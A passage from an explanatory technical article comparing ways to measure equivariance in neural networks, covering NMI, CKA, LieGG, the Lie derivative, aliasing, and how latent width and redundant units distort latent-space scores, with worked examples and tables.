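To test this, Schlesinger and colleagues took all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels and applied either the Sobel edge filter from the first section or the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours in the same way in all directions. They reduced each filter's output to two values per pixel and summed the values in each quadrant.

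| Rotation | Sobel | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

The Laplacian is equivariant under rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The Sobel filter is equivariant only under the 180-degree rotation, and NMI detects this even though the change of sign isn't specified in advance. The Sobel filter's equivariance fails at 90 degrees for the same reason that T alone failed in the four-pixel example. The response to the rotated image depends on edges in the other direction, which the response to the original image doesn't capture.

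Summing over quadrants was necessary because NMI becomes meaningless when outputs rarely repeat. If every image has its own output, even a shuffled pairing of the outputs is one-to-one. Schlesinger and colleagues found that, for the unfiltered images, real and shuffled pairs both shared 16 bits, the maximum. The Laplacian at full resolution produced 45,707 different outputs, and shuffled pairs shared 14.4 of a possible 15.5 bits. Summing over quadrants reduced the number of different outputs to 486, and shuffled pairs then shared 0.8 of a possible 7.3 bits.

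The problem is worst for real hidden layers, because two images almost never produce exactly the same list of decimal numbers. Any layer that gives every input a different output would score 1, however disorderly its response to rotation. A practical test has to restrict the permitted rules again, as Schlesinger and colleagues do with CKA.

### Comparing patterns of similarity with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of representations by how similar each considers every pair of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing different networks. Let the rows of X be the vectors f(xᵢ) and the rows of Y the vectors f(gxᵢ), after subtracting the average vector from each set. The table XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of original representations, and YYᵀ does the same for the transformed ones. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each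 treated as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose the transformation rotates or reflects the hidden vectors, so that Y = XQ for an orthogonal matrix Q. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The two tables are identical and CKA is 1. Stretching every vector by the same factor multiplies the whole table by a constant, which doesn't affect the cosine. With the pooled edge detectors, a quarter turn changed (9, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 9, 1, 1) and would change (7, 3, 1, 1) to (1, 7, 3, 1). Both vectors change a lot, but their dot product is 68 before and after the turn. Because CKA compares relationships between images, it can be computed without knowing that the rule shifts each number by one position.

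Schlesinger and colleagues apply CKA to each layer and each group element, and call the test CKALE. They tested networks built to be equivariant to various sets of rotations, rotating the input in half-degree steps. The error, 1 − CKA, fell to zero at the angles in each network's group. Between those angles, it rose to at most 0.04 for a network with 16 built-in rotations and 0.51 for one with none.

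### When CKA is below 1

A CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance only for rules that rotate or reflect the space. For example, the hidden pair (2x, y) in the first section's averaging example is exactly equivariant under the rule (u, v) → (2v, u/2). If x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the formula still gives a CKA of only 8/17, or about 0.47, because the rule stretches one coordinate and shrinks the other.

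Schlesinger and colleagues defend the restriction with a theorem that any linear action of a finite group, or of a continuous group such as all rotations, becomes orthogonal after a suitable change of coordinates. In the example, halving the first coordinate turns the rule into a plain swap, and CKA rises to 1. But CKA is measured in the trained network's own coordinates, which may not be suitable. Schlesinger and colleagues assume that networks trained with augmentation have nearly suitable coordinates, and argue that the effects of any deviation largely cancel when they compare two networks with the same architecture.

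In some networks, the nonlinear function gives a firmer basis for assuming that the hidden action is orthogonal. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that the hidden action in an equivariant tanh network only reorders units and changes their signs, so it is always orthogonal. The CKA test is therefore exact for such a network, ignoring units that are redundant or do not affect the output. An equivariant ReLU layer can still score below 1, because its action may also rescale units.

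### What a CKA of 1 leaves open

An invariant layer also has a CKA of 1, because its two tables come from the same vectors, so CKA alone can't distinguish invariance from other kinds of equivariance. An invariance score such as the latent-space G-EED can distinguish them, because the pooled edge detectors deviate a lot from the orbit mean, while an invariant layer doesn't deviate from it at all.

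Even if CKA is 1 for each rotation, the rules may not combine into an action. Suppose a layer outputs a vector v for an upright image, and v again after the image has made two quarter turns, but outputs v rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise after one or three quarter turns. Comparing upright images with each turned set gives a CKA of 1 every time. If one image's upright vector is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the layer outputs (0, 1) for both the first image turned once and the second image upright. After a further quarter turn, it outputs (1, 0) for the first and (−1, 0) for the second, so no single rule for a quarter turn can be right for both.

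The dataset in this example contains only upright images. If it contained every orientation, one rule would have to account for both changes, and CKA would fall below 1. Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for vectors of length 1. If a transformation preserves the dot product between the vectors for every pair of inputs, a single orthogonal matrix describes its effect on almost all inputs, and multiplying the matrices for successive transformations gives the matrix for their combination. A perfect score on complete orbits is therefore much stronger evidence than one on upright images, although a finite sample cannot guarantee the same result on other inputs.

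Trained networks don't reach a CKA of exactly 1, and a value close to 1 is compatible with a sizeable error. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated the input to a network with built-in equivariance by about 115 degrees and measured the error directly with the known rule. The error was 13% of the size of the representation, because rotating a square grid by that angle requires interpolation. Keeping only some of the positions in the maps raised it to 22%, and blurring the maps first brought it back to 15%. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because small errors spread over all the features hardly change the pattern of similarities between images. The measure was still working, since shuffled pairs scored about 0.07 or less.

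### Comparing the measures on known cases

A nonlinear rule is harder for all the practical measures. Schlesinger and colleagues took the filter outputs from the NMI test, formed weighted sums of them, and squared some of the sums. Squares are common in real networks, for example where a layer computes the length of a vector, and they can turn a linear rule into a nonlinear one. If a transformation flips the sign of v₂, then (v₁ + v₂)² becomes (v₁ − v₂)², which no weighted sum of v₁, v₂ and (v₁ + v₂)² can reproduce. The unsquared sums still contained all the information, so the Laplacian's output remained exactly equivariant.

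NMI still gave 1.000 for the Laplacian and 0.195 for the Sobel filter. Linear CKA gave 0.738 and 0.007. Fitted linear maps and Procrustes alignment also ranked the two filters correctly, but they left errors of around 0.7 on the Laplacian, and errors that large would normally suggest a filter is not equivariant. The local equivariance error (LEE), in a version that counts any change in the outputs as error, gave 1.36 and 1.40, barely different from its null baseline of 1.41.

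Schlesinger and colleagues summarise these results as ratios between the two filters: 104 for linear CKA, 1.55 for the fitted map and 2.01 for Procrustes. CKA's ratio is inflated because it divides one similarity by another that is almost zero, while the other two ratios divide errors. Expressed as an error, 1 − CKA is 0.262 for the Laplacian and 0.993 for the Sobel filter, a ratio of 3.8. CKA still separates the filters best of the three, but by a much smaller margin. It also has the fault they find in the fitted maps, since a reader who saw only the Laplacian's score of 0.738 would conclude that an exactly equivariant output was not equivariant.

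CKA can completely fail to detect a rule that ignores geometry. In another test, Schlesinger and colleagues randomly relabelled the Laplacian's possible outputs, which loses no information. NMI stayed at 1.000, but linear CKA fell to 0.038. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, since a network's next layer begins with a linear step and could not easily use a rule that amounts to an arbitrary lookup table.

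*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) addresses the reverse problem, in which the transformation of the input is unknown. The method looks for a matrix h, called a generator, such that changing x to x + thx, for tiny t, leaves a network's output F unchanged. The output changes by about t ∇F(x) · hx, where ∇F(x) lists how strongly F responds to each input coordinate. Setting this change to zero gives one linear equation for h per data point, and a standard matrix decomposition finds the h that comes closest to satisfying all of them. The average squared error that remains, called the symmetry variance, measures how far the network is from invariance under the transformation that h generates. For F(x) = x₁² + x₂², the equations force h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 0 and h₂₁ = −h₁₂, so h generates rotations.

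Schlesinger and colleagues built one network with an invariant output and another with an equivariant output. LieGG's symmetry variance was 0.00003 for the first and 0.437 for the second, while 1 − CKA was zero for both. LieGG therefore doesn't detect equivariance when the output changes with the input. This is by design, because Moskalev and colleagues derived it from the difference between F(gx) and F(x), which measures only invariance. When the output is invariant, LieGG can be used without knowing the symmetry in advance, and on point clouds it ranked an exactly symmetric network first, while LEE ranked it last.

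## How is equivariance measured for small, continuous transformations?

Most of the tests described so far use a short list of transformations, such as quarter turns. Real objects can turn by any angle and move by any distance, so other measures use very small rotations and shifts. The main one, the local equivariance error (LEE), measures how fast equivariance fails as the input begins to move. These tests are complicated by the fact that a digital image has no values between its pixels.

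### Why the test itself causes errors

Unlike a quarter turn, a 45-degree rotation or a half-pixel shift puts the new grid points between the old ones, so software has to estimate each new value by interpolating from nearby pixels. According to *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025), the resulting error vanishes when the transformation maps the grid onto itself.

Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 4, 0, 0. If we shift it half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbours, we get 0, 2, 2, 0. Shifting it back the same way gives 1, 2, 1, 0, a blurred version of the original. A network that returned its input unchanged would therefore show an error in this test, even though it is perfectly equivariant. A whole-pixel shift doesn't cause this error, because reversing it restores the row exactly.

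The circular mask that Kvinge and colleagues used does not remove the effects of interpolation inside the circle. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) applies the same kind of mask in both training and testing.

Running the test without a network can show how much error comes from interpolation. Schlesinger and colleagues computed 1 − CKA between the raw pixels of handwritten digits and rotated copies of them. On a grid of 29 by 29 pixels, the result was exactly 0 for quarter turns and about 0.00012 for other multiples of 22.5 degrees. The error was about three times as large for the features of a convolutional layer with 16 built-in rotations, so the layer amplified it. Both errors disappeared on a grid of 113 by 113. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) instead subtracts the error of a fully invariant reference network.

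Interpolation can also limit how good a score can get. In *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) tested whether an image generator's output shifts along with its input. They scored the match in decibels, with each 10-decibel increase meaning a mean squared error ten times smaller. One generator scored 63.0 for whole-pixel shifts and 46.4 for fractional shifts, and another scored 66.7 and 45.9, so the two scores rank the generators in opposite orders. No fractional score in their tests exceeded 50, which they attribute to the choice of interpolation filter. Every filter involves some trade-off, such as losing fine detail, and the generator's trade-off may differ from the test's.

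Kvinge and colleagues found that channelwise equivariance declined from block to block, especially in networks with built-in C8 equivariance, and conjecture that interpolation errors accumulate. *REViT* (2026) also reports that errors build up for groups containing 45-degree turns, even in a network that is equivariant in theory. But the decline could also come from the measurement. The channelwise score rotates the hidden maps as well as the image, and pooling makes these maps smaller in each block, so interpolation damages a larger share of their detail. Scoring the quarter turns separately would help test this, because they need no interpolation.

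### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, replace the choice of a particular angle or distance with a rate of change. Their method transforms the input by a small amount t, runs the network, undoes the change that an equivariant network would have made to the output, and records how fast the result changes with t. If gₜ is the transformation of size t, the Lie derivative is

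L f(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)], evaluated at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the expression in brackets is f(x) for every t, so the derivative is zero.

Take f(x) = x², where x is a single number and gₜ adds t to it. Suppose we expect the output to increase by t as well. Transforming the input gives (x + t)², and undoing the expected change gives (x + t)² − t. The Lie derivative is the rate of change of this expression at t = 0, which is 2x − 1. For f(x) = x + 3, the same steps give (x + t + 3) − t = x + 3, which does not depend on t, so the Lie derivative is 0.

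For x², the derivative is also 0 at x = 1/2, although the function is not equivariant. A score therefore has to average over many inputs:

LEE(f) = average over x of ‖L f(x)‖² / d

Here d is the number of outputs. For x² and the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the derivatives are −1, 1 and 3, so the LEE is (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.7. In a test for invariance there is nothing to undo, so the derivatives would be 0, 2 and 4 and the LEE would be about 6.7.

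A large rotation is a series of many tiny ones. Gruver and colleagues prove that if the Lie derivative is zero for every input and every basic direction of movement, the function is equivariant under the whole group, provided small steps can reach every element. Small steps can't reach reflections, so the result doesn't cover them. LEE is also unsuitable for a network that is equivariant only under quarter turns, because it tests rotations just above zero degrees, where such a network need not be equivariant.

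In practice, the derivative is neither zero nor known for every input, and Gruver and colleagues call it only a proxy for equivariance under large transformations. In their survey of 410 image classifiers, however, shifts of up to 10 pixels gave trends similar to those from the derivative.

Software can compute the derivative automatically, so we don't have to choose a step size. But LEE still needs an interpolation rule, and Gruver and colleagues use one that averages neighbouring pixels. Shrinking the step does not necessarily remove the interpolation error. If we shift the row 0, 4, 0, 0 by a small fraction t of a pixel and back, the peak falls by about 8t, so the loss per unit of shift stays at about 8 as t shrinks.

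### Aliasing

Aliasing is the usual reason a network's layers break equivariance to small shifts. It occurs when a grid is too coarse to record a fast wave and records a slower one instead. A row of n pixels can represent waves of up to n/2 cycles. Suppose a row of eight pixels contains a cosine wave with three cycles, and a layer keeps only every second pixel. The remaining four pixels can represent at most two cycles, so the three-cycle wave appears as a one-cycle wave.

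The table shows what happens when the input wave moves to the right. The last column is the single-cycle wave moved by the correct distance.

| Shift of the input | Pixels the layer outputs | Output if the layer were equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| 1 pixel (half an output pixel) | −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 |
| 2 pixels (1 output pixel) | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 1, 0, −1 |

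When the input shifts by half an output pixel, every output value has the wrong sign. The error is zero for a shift of one whole output pixel, so a test that used only such shifts would make the layer look equivariant. The slow wave actually moves left, three times as far as the input moves right, and it lines up with the correct answer once the input has moved one whole output pixel.

Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing a wave of n cycles to one of n′ cycles increases the squared Lie derivative by an amount proportional to (n′ − n)² times the squared strength of the wave. Here n is 3 and n′ is −1, negative because the wave's direction is reversed, so (n′ − n)² is 16.

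Activation functions such as ReLU cause aliasing too, because they create new, faster waves. For example, squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, which is more than eight pixels can represent. We can't detect this with whole-pixel shifts, because an activation function treats every pixel alike, so shifting before or after it gives the same result. The order does matter when we shift by a fraction of a pixel. If two neighbouring pixels are 1 and −1, the value halfway between them is 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0. If we apply ReLU first, the pixels become 1 and 0, and the value halfway between them is 0.5.

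The same gap appears in normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations. In *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025) tested five kinds on feature maps from a trained network. For LayerNorm applied across channels, the average cosine distance from exact equivariance was about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for whole-pixel shifts and 0.0024 for arbitrary ones. This layer divides each position by a different number, which creates new frequencies. The error for BatchNorm, which divides a whole channel by one number, stayed near 10⁻⁶ even for arbitrary shifts.

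The gap also appears in whole networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested a small vision transformer with a downsampling method designed for whole-pixel shifts. The transformer's predicted class stayed the same for 100% of images after a random whole-pixel shift, but for only 87.5% after a half-pixel shift.

### Where in the network does the error arise?

The Lie derivative follows a chain rule, which makes it possible to divide a network's error among its layers. If the network first applies h and then f,

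L(f ∘ h)(x) = (L f)(h(x)) + J · (L h)(x)

J is the Jacobian of f at h(x), the matrix that describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The first term is the error that f adds, and the second is the error from h after f has amplified or weakened it. In a longer network, each layer contributes one term, which describes how that layer's error affects the final output.

Suppose the first layer is h(x) = x² and the second is f(u) = 3u, and the input, the hidden number and the output should all increase by t. The Lie derivative of h is 2x − 1, as before, and that of f is 3 − 1 = 2. The whole network's is 2 + 3(2x − 1) = 6x − 1. At x = 1, the first layer contributes 3 and the second contributes 2, for a total of 5.

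These contributions can cancel. At x = 0 they are −3 and 2, so their sizes add up to 5, although the size of the network's total error is only 1. Gruver and colleagues acknowledge that these two quantities can differ.

The split also depends on the action we assume for the hidden layer, which they do not discuss. If we expect the hidden number to stay the same in this example, the contributions at x = 1 become 6 and −1. The total is still 5 because the hidden action cancels out, but the first layer's contribution is now larger than the total. For image shifts, the natural choice is that the maps of a convolutional layer should move with the image. For rotations, the choice is less certain because the channels may also change places.

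Gruver and colleagues applied the chain rule to trained classifiers and averaged each layer's contribution to the error over 20 photographs. In the convolutional networks, much of the error under shifts came from downsampling and activation functions. In vision transformers, the first step contributed most. It cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, using a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time, so it downsamples drastically. The rest of the error was spread evenly over the other nonlinear parts, including LayerNorm and self-attention, the step in which patches exchange information.

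In ResNet50, each layer's share of the equivariance error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts. Gruver and colleagues take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause. The argument is reasonable because ordinary convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so if the filters were the main cause, their share of the error should have been larger for rotation.

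Changing the layers suspected of causing equivariance error is a stronger test of their role than attributing the error to them. Michaeli and Soudry replaced the downsampling, activation functions and LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with versions designed to prevent aliasing. The share of images that kept their predicted class after a half-pixel shift rose from 82.0% to 98.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 70%. They also changed how the network treats image borders and left out positional encodings, which represent each patch's position, so these changes may account for some of the improvement.

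### Dividing by N or by the square root of N

Gruver and colleagues compared LEE with the two measures from Karras and colleagues, adapted to single layers. They shifted a layer's input by up to 12.5% of its width or height, ran the layer, shifted the output back, and compared it with the output for the unshifted input. The measure based on whole-pixel shifts missed the contribution of activation functions, as expected. The one based on fractional shifts detected it, but its ranking of the layers depended on how they adjusted for layer size.

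A layer outputs N numbers, where N is the number of channels times the height and width of each map. Larger layers have larger total errors because they add up more numbers, so it seems fair to divide the total by some measure of the layer's size. Gruver and colleagues tried dividing by N and by √N, and the two choices gave radically different pictures of how much each layer appeared to contribute. An example with two invented layers shows how this can happen.

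| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the output (N) | 640,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of the error vector | 80 | 4 |
| Error divided by N | 0.000125 | 0.0004 |
| Error divided by √N | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Dividing by N makes the late layer look about three times worse, and dividing by √N makes the early layer look 2.5 times worse.

Gruver and colleagues describe the choice of divisor as relatively arbitrary, but there is a case for √N. If each of N numbers is off by e, the error vector has length e√N, so dividing by √N recovers e, the typical error per number. Dividing by N gives e/√N, which shrinks as the layer grows even if the error per number stays the same. N is the right divisor for squared lengths, which is how the LEE formula uses it. Unlike either divisor, the chain rule accounts for how much an error matters to the rest of the network, because it expresses every layer's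 error as a change in the same output.

We lose that advantage if we instead compute LEE separately for the part of the network up to each layer. Gruver and colleagues tried this on ResNet50, rescaling the outputs for comparison. The error rose quickly in the early layers and more slowly in later ones. Even with rescaling, they found different types of layer hard to compare. For example, ReLU sets many values to zero, which shrinks the error along with the representation.

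### When LEE ranks networks in the wrong order

LEE undoes the expected change at the output, which requires an assumption about what that change is. Schlesinger and colleagues used point clouds to show how this can go wrong. Point clouds are sets of points with coordinates instead of pixels, so rotating them requires no interpolation. They compared a network that has exact rotation equivariance built in to three versions of an ordinary network, using a normalised form of LEE, ‖L f‖ / ‖f‖. In both columns, lower values should mean more equivariance.

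| Network | Normalised LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in equivariance | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, trained with rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotated data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

LEE ranks the two trained ordinary networks in the correct order, but it puts the provably equivariant network last and the untrained one first. CKA ranks all four in the expected order.

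The equivariant network probably got its bad score of 0.9999 because the test uses the wrong action. Schlesinger and colleagues say that LEE in practice treats image-like outputs as turning with the image and all other outputs as fixed. Suppose instead that a network's features come in pairs (a, b) that rotate with the point cloud. As the cloud starts to turn, each pair changes at the rate (−b, a), which has the same length as (a, b). A test that treats the features as fixed counts all of this change as error, so the ratio is exactly 1. With the correct action, the network's score would be 0.

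The untrained network has the opposite problem, because its features are nearly constant. Suppose two features are close to (10, 10) for every cloud, and the feature vectors of different clouds are only 0.1 apart. If the features change at a rate of 0.1 as a cloud turns, turning a cloud changes them as much as replacing it with another cloud. Yet the ratio is only 0.1/14.1, or about 0.007, which looks like excellent invariance. Dividing by the distance between the feature vectors of different clouds, as the latent-space score does with its constant M, would reveal the problem.

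As evidence for this explanation, Schlesinger and colleagues report that the untrained network's output responded over 700 times less strongly to its input than the other networks' outputs did. That figure probably overstates the effect. Dividing by ‖f‖ cancels any overall shrinking of the features, and the untrained network's score is only 1.5 to 2.5 times lower than the trained ordinary networks' scores. Most of the 700-fold difference therefore probably comes from the features being small rather than constant.

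The original LEE formula squares the derivative and divides by the number of outputs rather than the size of the features. Using it here would not have solved the problem, because assuming the wrong action would still add error. The untrained network would probably score even better, since nothing would correct for its small features. The criticism applies less to Gruver and colleagues' main use of LEE, which is testing the class probabilities of trained classifiers. These probabilities should stay the same when the image moves, so the assumed action is correct, and they have a fixed scale. However, an unresponsive classifier would still get a good score, as it does with the softmax G-EED.

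CKA is not a substitute when aliasing is the concern, because it did not detect the downsampling error in the previous section's test.

Even with a suitable action, LEE can mislead if it is measured on the wrong part of a network. In *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network*, Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) applied LEE to networks that separate a song into vocals and instruments. The transformation was a change in the number of audio samples per second. They found that raw LEE varied greatly with the scale of the output, so they too divided by ‖f‖, and then took the logarithm. They compared ten versions of one network, trained at 32,000 samples per second and tested at 8,000 and 16,000.

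The versions that should have been more robust according to their LEE lost more quality at the lower rates. When Imamura and colleagues measured only the component that assigns parts of the sound to sources, the correlation had the expected sign at both rates. The ten versions differed only in the initial bandwidth of their filters, so the pattern may not hold for other designs.

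## Why can scores from models with different latent dimensions not be compared directly?

Networks with different architectures often have latent spaces of different widths. For example, ResNet50's has 2,048 dimensions and DenseNet121's has 1,024. In the caption of a chart that shows latent-space scores for ResNet50, DenseNet121 and AlexNet, Kvinge and colleagues warn that different models are "not necessarily comparable" because their latent dimensions can differ. They don't explain how the dimension affects the score, but we can derive this from the formula. Width alone distorts the Euclidean score only slightly once we divide by M. The larger problem is that networks differ in how much of their latent space is used for features that respond to the transformation.

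### Copying every coordinate

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If we copy every coordinate r times, each term appears r times, so the distance grows by a factor of √r. For example, (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart, but with four copies of each coordinate they are 10 apart.

The wider network still computes the same function if we divide the classifier's weight for each copy by r, because the r copies together then contribute exactly what the original coordinate did. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) used this trick to enlarge a trained network without changing its outputs, so that training could continue in the larger network. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies the same copy-and-rescale step to language models.

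Copying each coordinate r times multiplies an unnormalised score by √r, so four copies double it, although the network's behaviour has not changed. Dividing by M removes this effect because M also grows by a factor of √r. Dividing by the square root of the number of coordinates would remove it too, but the score would still depend on an arbitrary choice of units. The cosine version needs no correction here because copying multiplies both the dot product and the product of the two vectors' lengths by r.

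### Copying only some coordinates

M does not correct for uneven copying. Suppose a latent space has 200 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 across images. Rotation leaves 100 of them unchanged. The other 100 have no invariance, so they differ as much between two versions of an image as between two different images. Suppose also that the group contains many small rotations, so the ceiling on the score is close to 0.71.

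Two independent values with a variance of 1 have an average squared difference of 2. The typical distance between two images, M, is therefore √(200 × 2) = 20. The distance from the orbit mean is about √100 = 10, because only the varying coordinates contribute to it. The score is 10/20 = 0.50.

If we copy each invariant coordinate until there are 400 in total, and divide the classifier's weights for them by 4, the output stays the same for every input. The distance from the orbit mean is still 10, but M rises to √(500 × 2), or about 31.6, so the score falls to 0.32. Copying the varying coordinates instead raises the score to 0.63.

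| Latent space | Width | Distance from orbit mean | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invariant, 100 varying | 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 400 invariant, 400 varying | 800 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 400 invariant, 100 varying | 500 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.32 |
| 100 invariant, 400 varying | 500 | 20 | 31.6 | 0.63 |

All four latent spaces contain the same information, and all four networks can compute the same function. (For C8, every score would be about 6% lower, because the ceiling is lower.) In general, if the varying coordinates have a total variance V and the invariant ones have a total variance I, the score is about

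0.71 × √(V / (V + I))

The score therefore depends on the share of the variance that comes from coordinates affected by rotation, and copying can change that share.

Copying a coordinate r times has the same effect on Euclidean distances as multiplying it by √r, so copying is another form of the problem with stretched coordinates. The normalised variance of Quiroga and colleagues corrects for stretching but not for copying, because it averages over units. It would score the four latent spaces 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80. Whitening would treat exact copies as a single direction and restore the score of 0.50, if there were enough images to estimate the covariance.

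### Copies in trained networks

Uneven copying does not always change the score much. Chen and colleagues randomly choose which units to copy, so some units get several copies and others get none. If we widened the 200-coordinate space to 500 this way, about half of the 300 extra coordinates would be copies of invariant ones, and the score would normally stay between 0.48 and 0.52. The score changes a lot only if the copies come disproportionately from one kind of feature.

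Ordinary training can also produce near-copies. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept random subsets of the units in a network's last hidden layer, switched off the rest, and tested the network without retraining it. In a network with 512 such units, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, about 100 were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. They conclude that beyond a certain width, additional units repeat existing features, with a little independent noise in each copy. This redundancy appeared only in networks trained with weight decay and until they made no errors on the training images.

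They did not test whether invariant features get more copies than others. Almost any large enough subset could reconstruct the whole layer, so the copies were probably spread fairly evenly, and M works well in that case.

Noise in individual units can make a wide latent space look less invariant than the features a classifier extracts from it. Suppose a latent space represents hundreds of invariant features, each with a variance of 1, and 16 units carry each feature. Each unit also has its own noise, which has a variance of 0.25 and changes with each rotation. The latent-space score is √(0.25/2.5), or about 0.32, the same as with one unit per feature. But a classifier that averages the 16 units reduces the noise variance to about 0.016, and the averaged features would score only 0.09. Adding copies therefore makes the network's output more stable without improving the latent-space score.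 Whitening would make this latent space look even less invariant, because it would magnify the small differences between copies.

### How dimension affects unrelated vectors

The number of dimensions also determines how far apart unrelated vectors lie and how much their angles vary. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the distribution of the cosine between two vectors with uniformly random directions. In m dimensions, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/m, so the standard deviation is about 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048.

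Distances also bunch together, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions grows. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, two random vectors are about 32 apart in 512 dimensions and 64 apart in 2,048. The standard deviation is about 1 in both cases, so it falls from 3% of the average distance to 1.6%. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives a 300-dimensional example in which most pairs of points are about 25 apart and no pair is closer than 20. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found the same pattern in uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardising them, so the effect does not depend on a normal distribution.

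Cosine similarity has the same bunching problem, as *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) points out, although people often recommend it for high-dimensional data. This makes the cosine version of M unstable. Suppose we compute M from 200 independent, centred vectors, which give 19,900 pairs. The true average cosine is 0, but the measured average is typically off by about 0.0003 in 512 dimensions and 0.00016 in 2,048. If the average cosine within orbits is 0.90, dividing it by M typically gives a score of about 2,900 in 512 dimensions and 5,700 in 2,048, with a random sign. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the typical size of the score, even though the orbits are equally tight.

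Latent vectors from a ReLU network avoid this extreme because their coordinates have a positive average. If μ is the average vector and V is the total variance around it, the cosine between two unrelated vectors is close to

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + V)

M then mostly reflects the size of the average vector relative to the variation between images. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that the average direction dominates the uncentred representations in its study of language models. The size of μ depends on factors such as the activation function and the normalisation layers. Two architectures with equal widths and equal cosines within their orbits can therefore get different cosine scores.

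The Euclidean M is more stable, but the same score can have different practical consequences. Suppose a rotated copy of an image lies at a distance of M/2 from the original, which corresponds to a C8 score of about 0.33. In a sample of 200 images, about 10 of the 199 others will be closer to the original than the rotated copy is if the representations vary equally in 5 directions, but practically none will be if they vary equally in 50. A nearest-neighbour search for rotated copies would therefore be far more successful with the second network.

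### Effective dimension

That example counts the directions in which the representations vary, because coordinates that never vary, or that copy others, don't spread images out in new directions. One common way to count them is the participation ratio. We first find the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another, and then calculate

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

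Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4. If one has a variance of 10 and the other three have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 169/103, or about 1.6, because most of the variance lies in one direction. The four latent spaces in the copying example have ratios of 200, 200, 147 and 147, although their widths range from 200 to 800.

For centred vectors of roughly equal length, the variance of a chance cosine is about 1/PR, where PR is the participation ratio, rather than 1 divided by the width. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) measured the participation ratio of 20 image networks on 1,854 photographs of objects. The table shows how misleading the nominal width is for five of these networks. Its last two columns are calculated from the width and the participation ratio.

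| Network | Width | Participation ratio | Chance cosine, standard deviation implied by width | Chance cosine, standard deviation implied by PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained with labels | 2,048 | 130.5 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| ResNet50, trained with Barlow Twins (no labels) | 2,048 | 240.8 | 0.022 | 0.064 |
| VGG19, trained with labels | 4,096 | 160.7 | 0.016 | 0.079 |
| DINOv2 Large, a vision transformer trained without labels | 1,024 | 476.3 | 0.031 | 0.046 |
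| CLIP ResNet50, trained on images with captions | 1,024 | 47.2 | 0.031 | 0.146 |

Chance cosines should vary more in DINOv2 than in the ordinary ResNet50 if width determines their spread, but only about half as much if the participation ratio does. The two networks with a width of 1,024 differ tenfold in participation ratio, which is more than any two of the networks differ in width.

The intrinsic dimension is a different quantity: the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the data lie. It also depends little on width. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) cites measurements from 2019 that put the intrinsic dimension of image representations between 12 and 19, in spaces with 128 to 512 dimensions. In the language models that *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examined, every layer was 4,096 wide,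 but the estimated intrinsic dimension changed from layer to layer.

Networks with very different participation ratios can have almost the same intrinsic dimension, as the ordinary ResNet50 (28.3) and DINOv2 (26.9) did in the study of 20 networks. The participation ratio is the better guide to how average distances and cosines behave, and so to M. The intrinsic dimension is more informative about close neighbours, because it describes the data at small distances.

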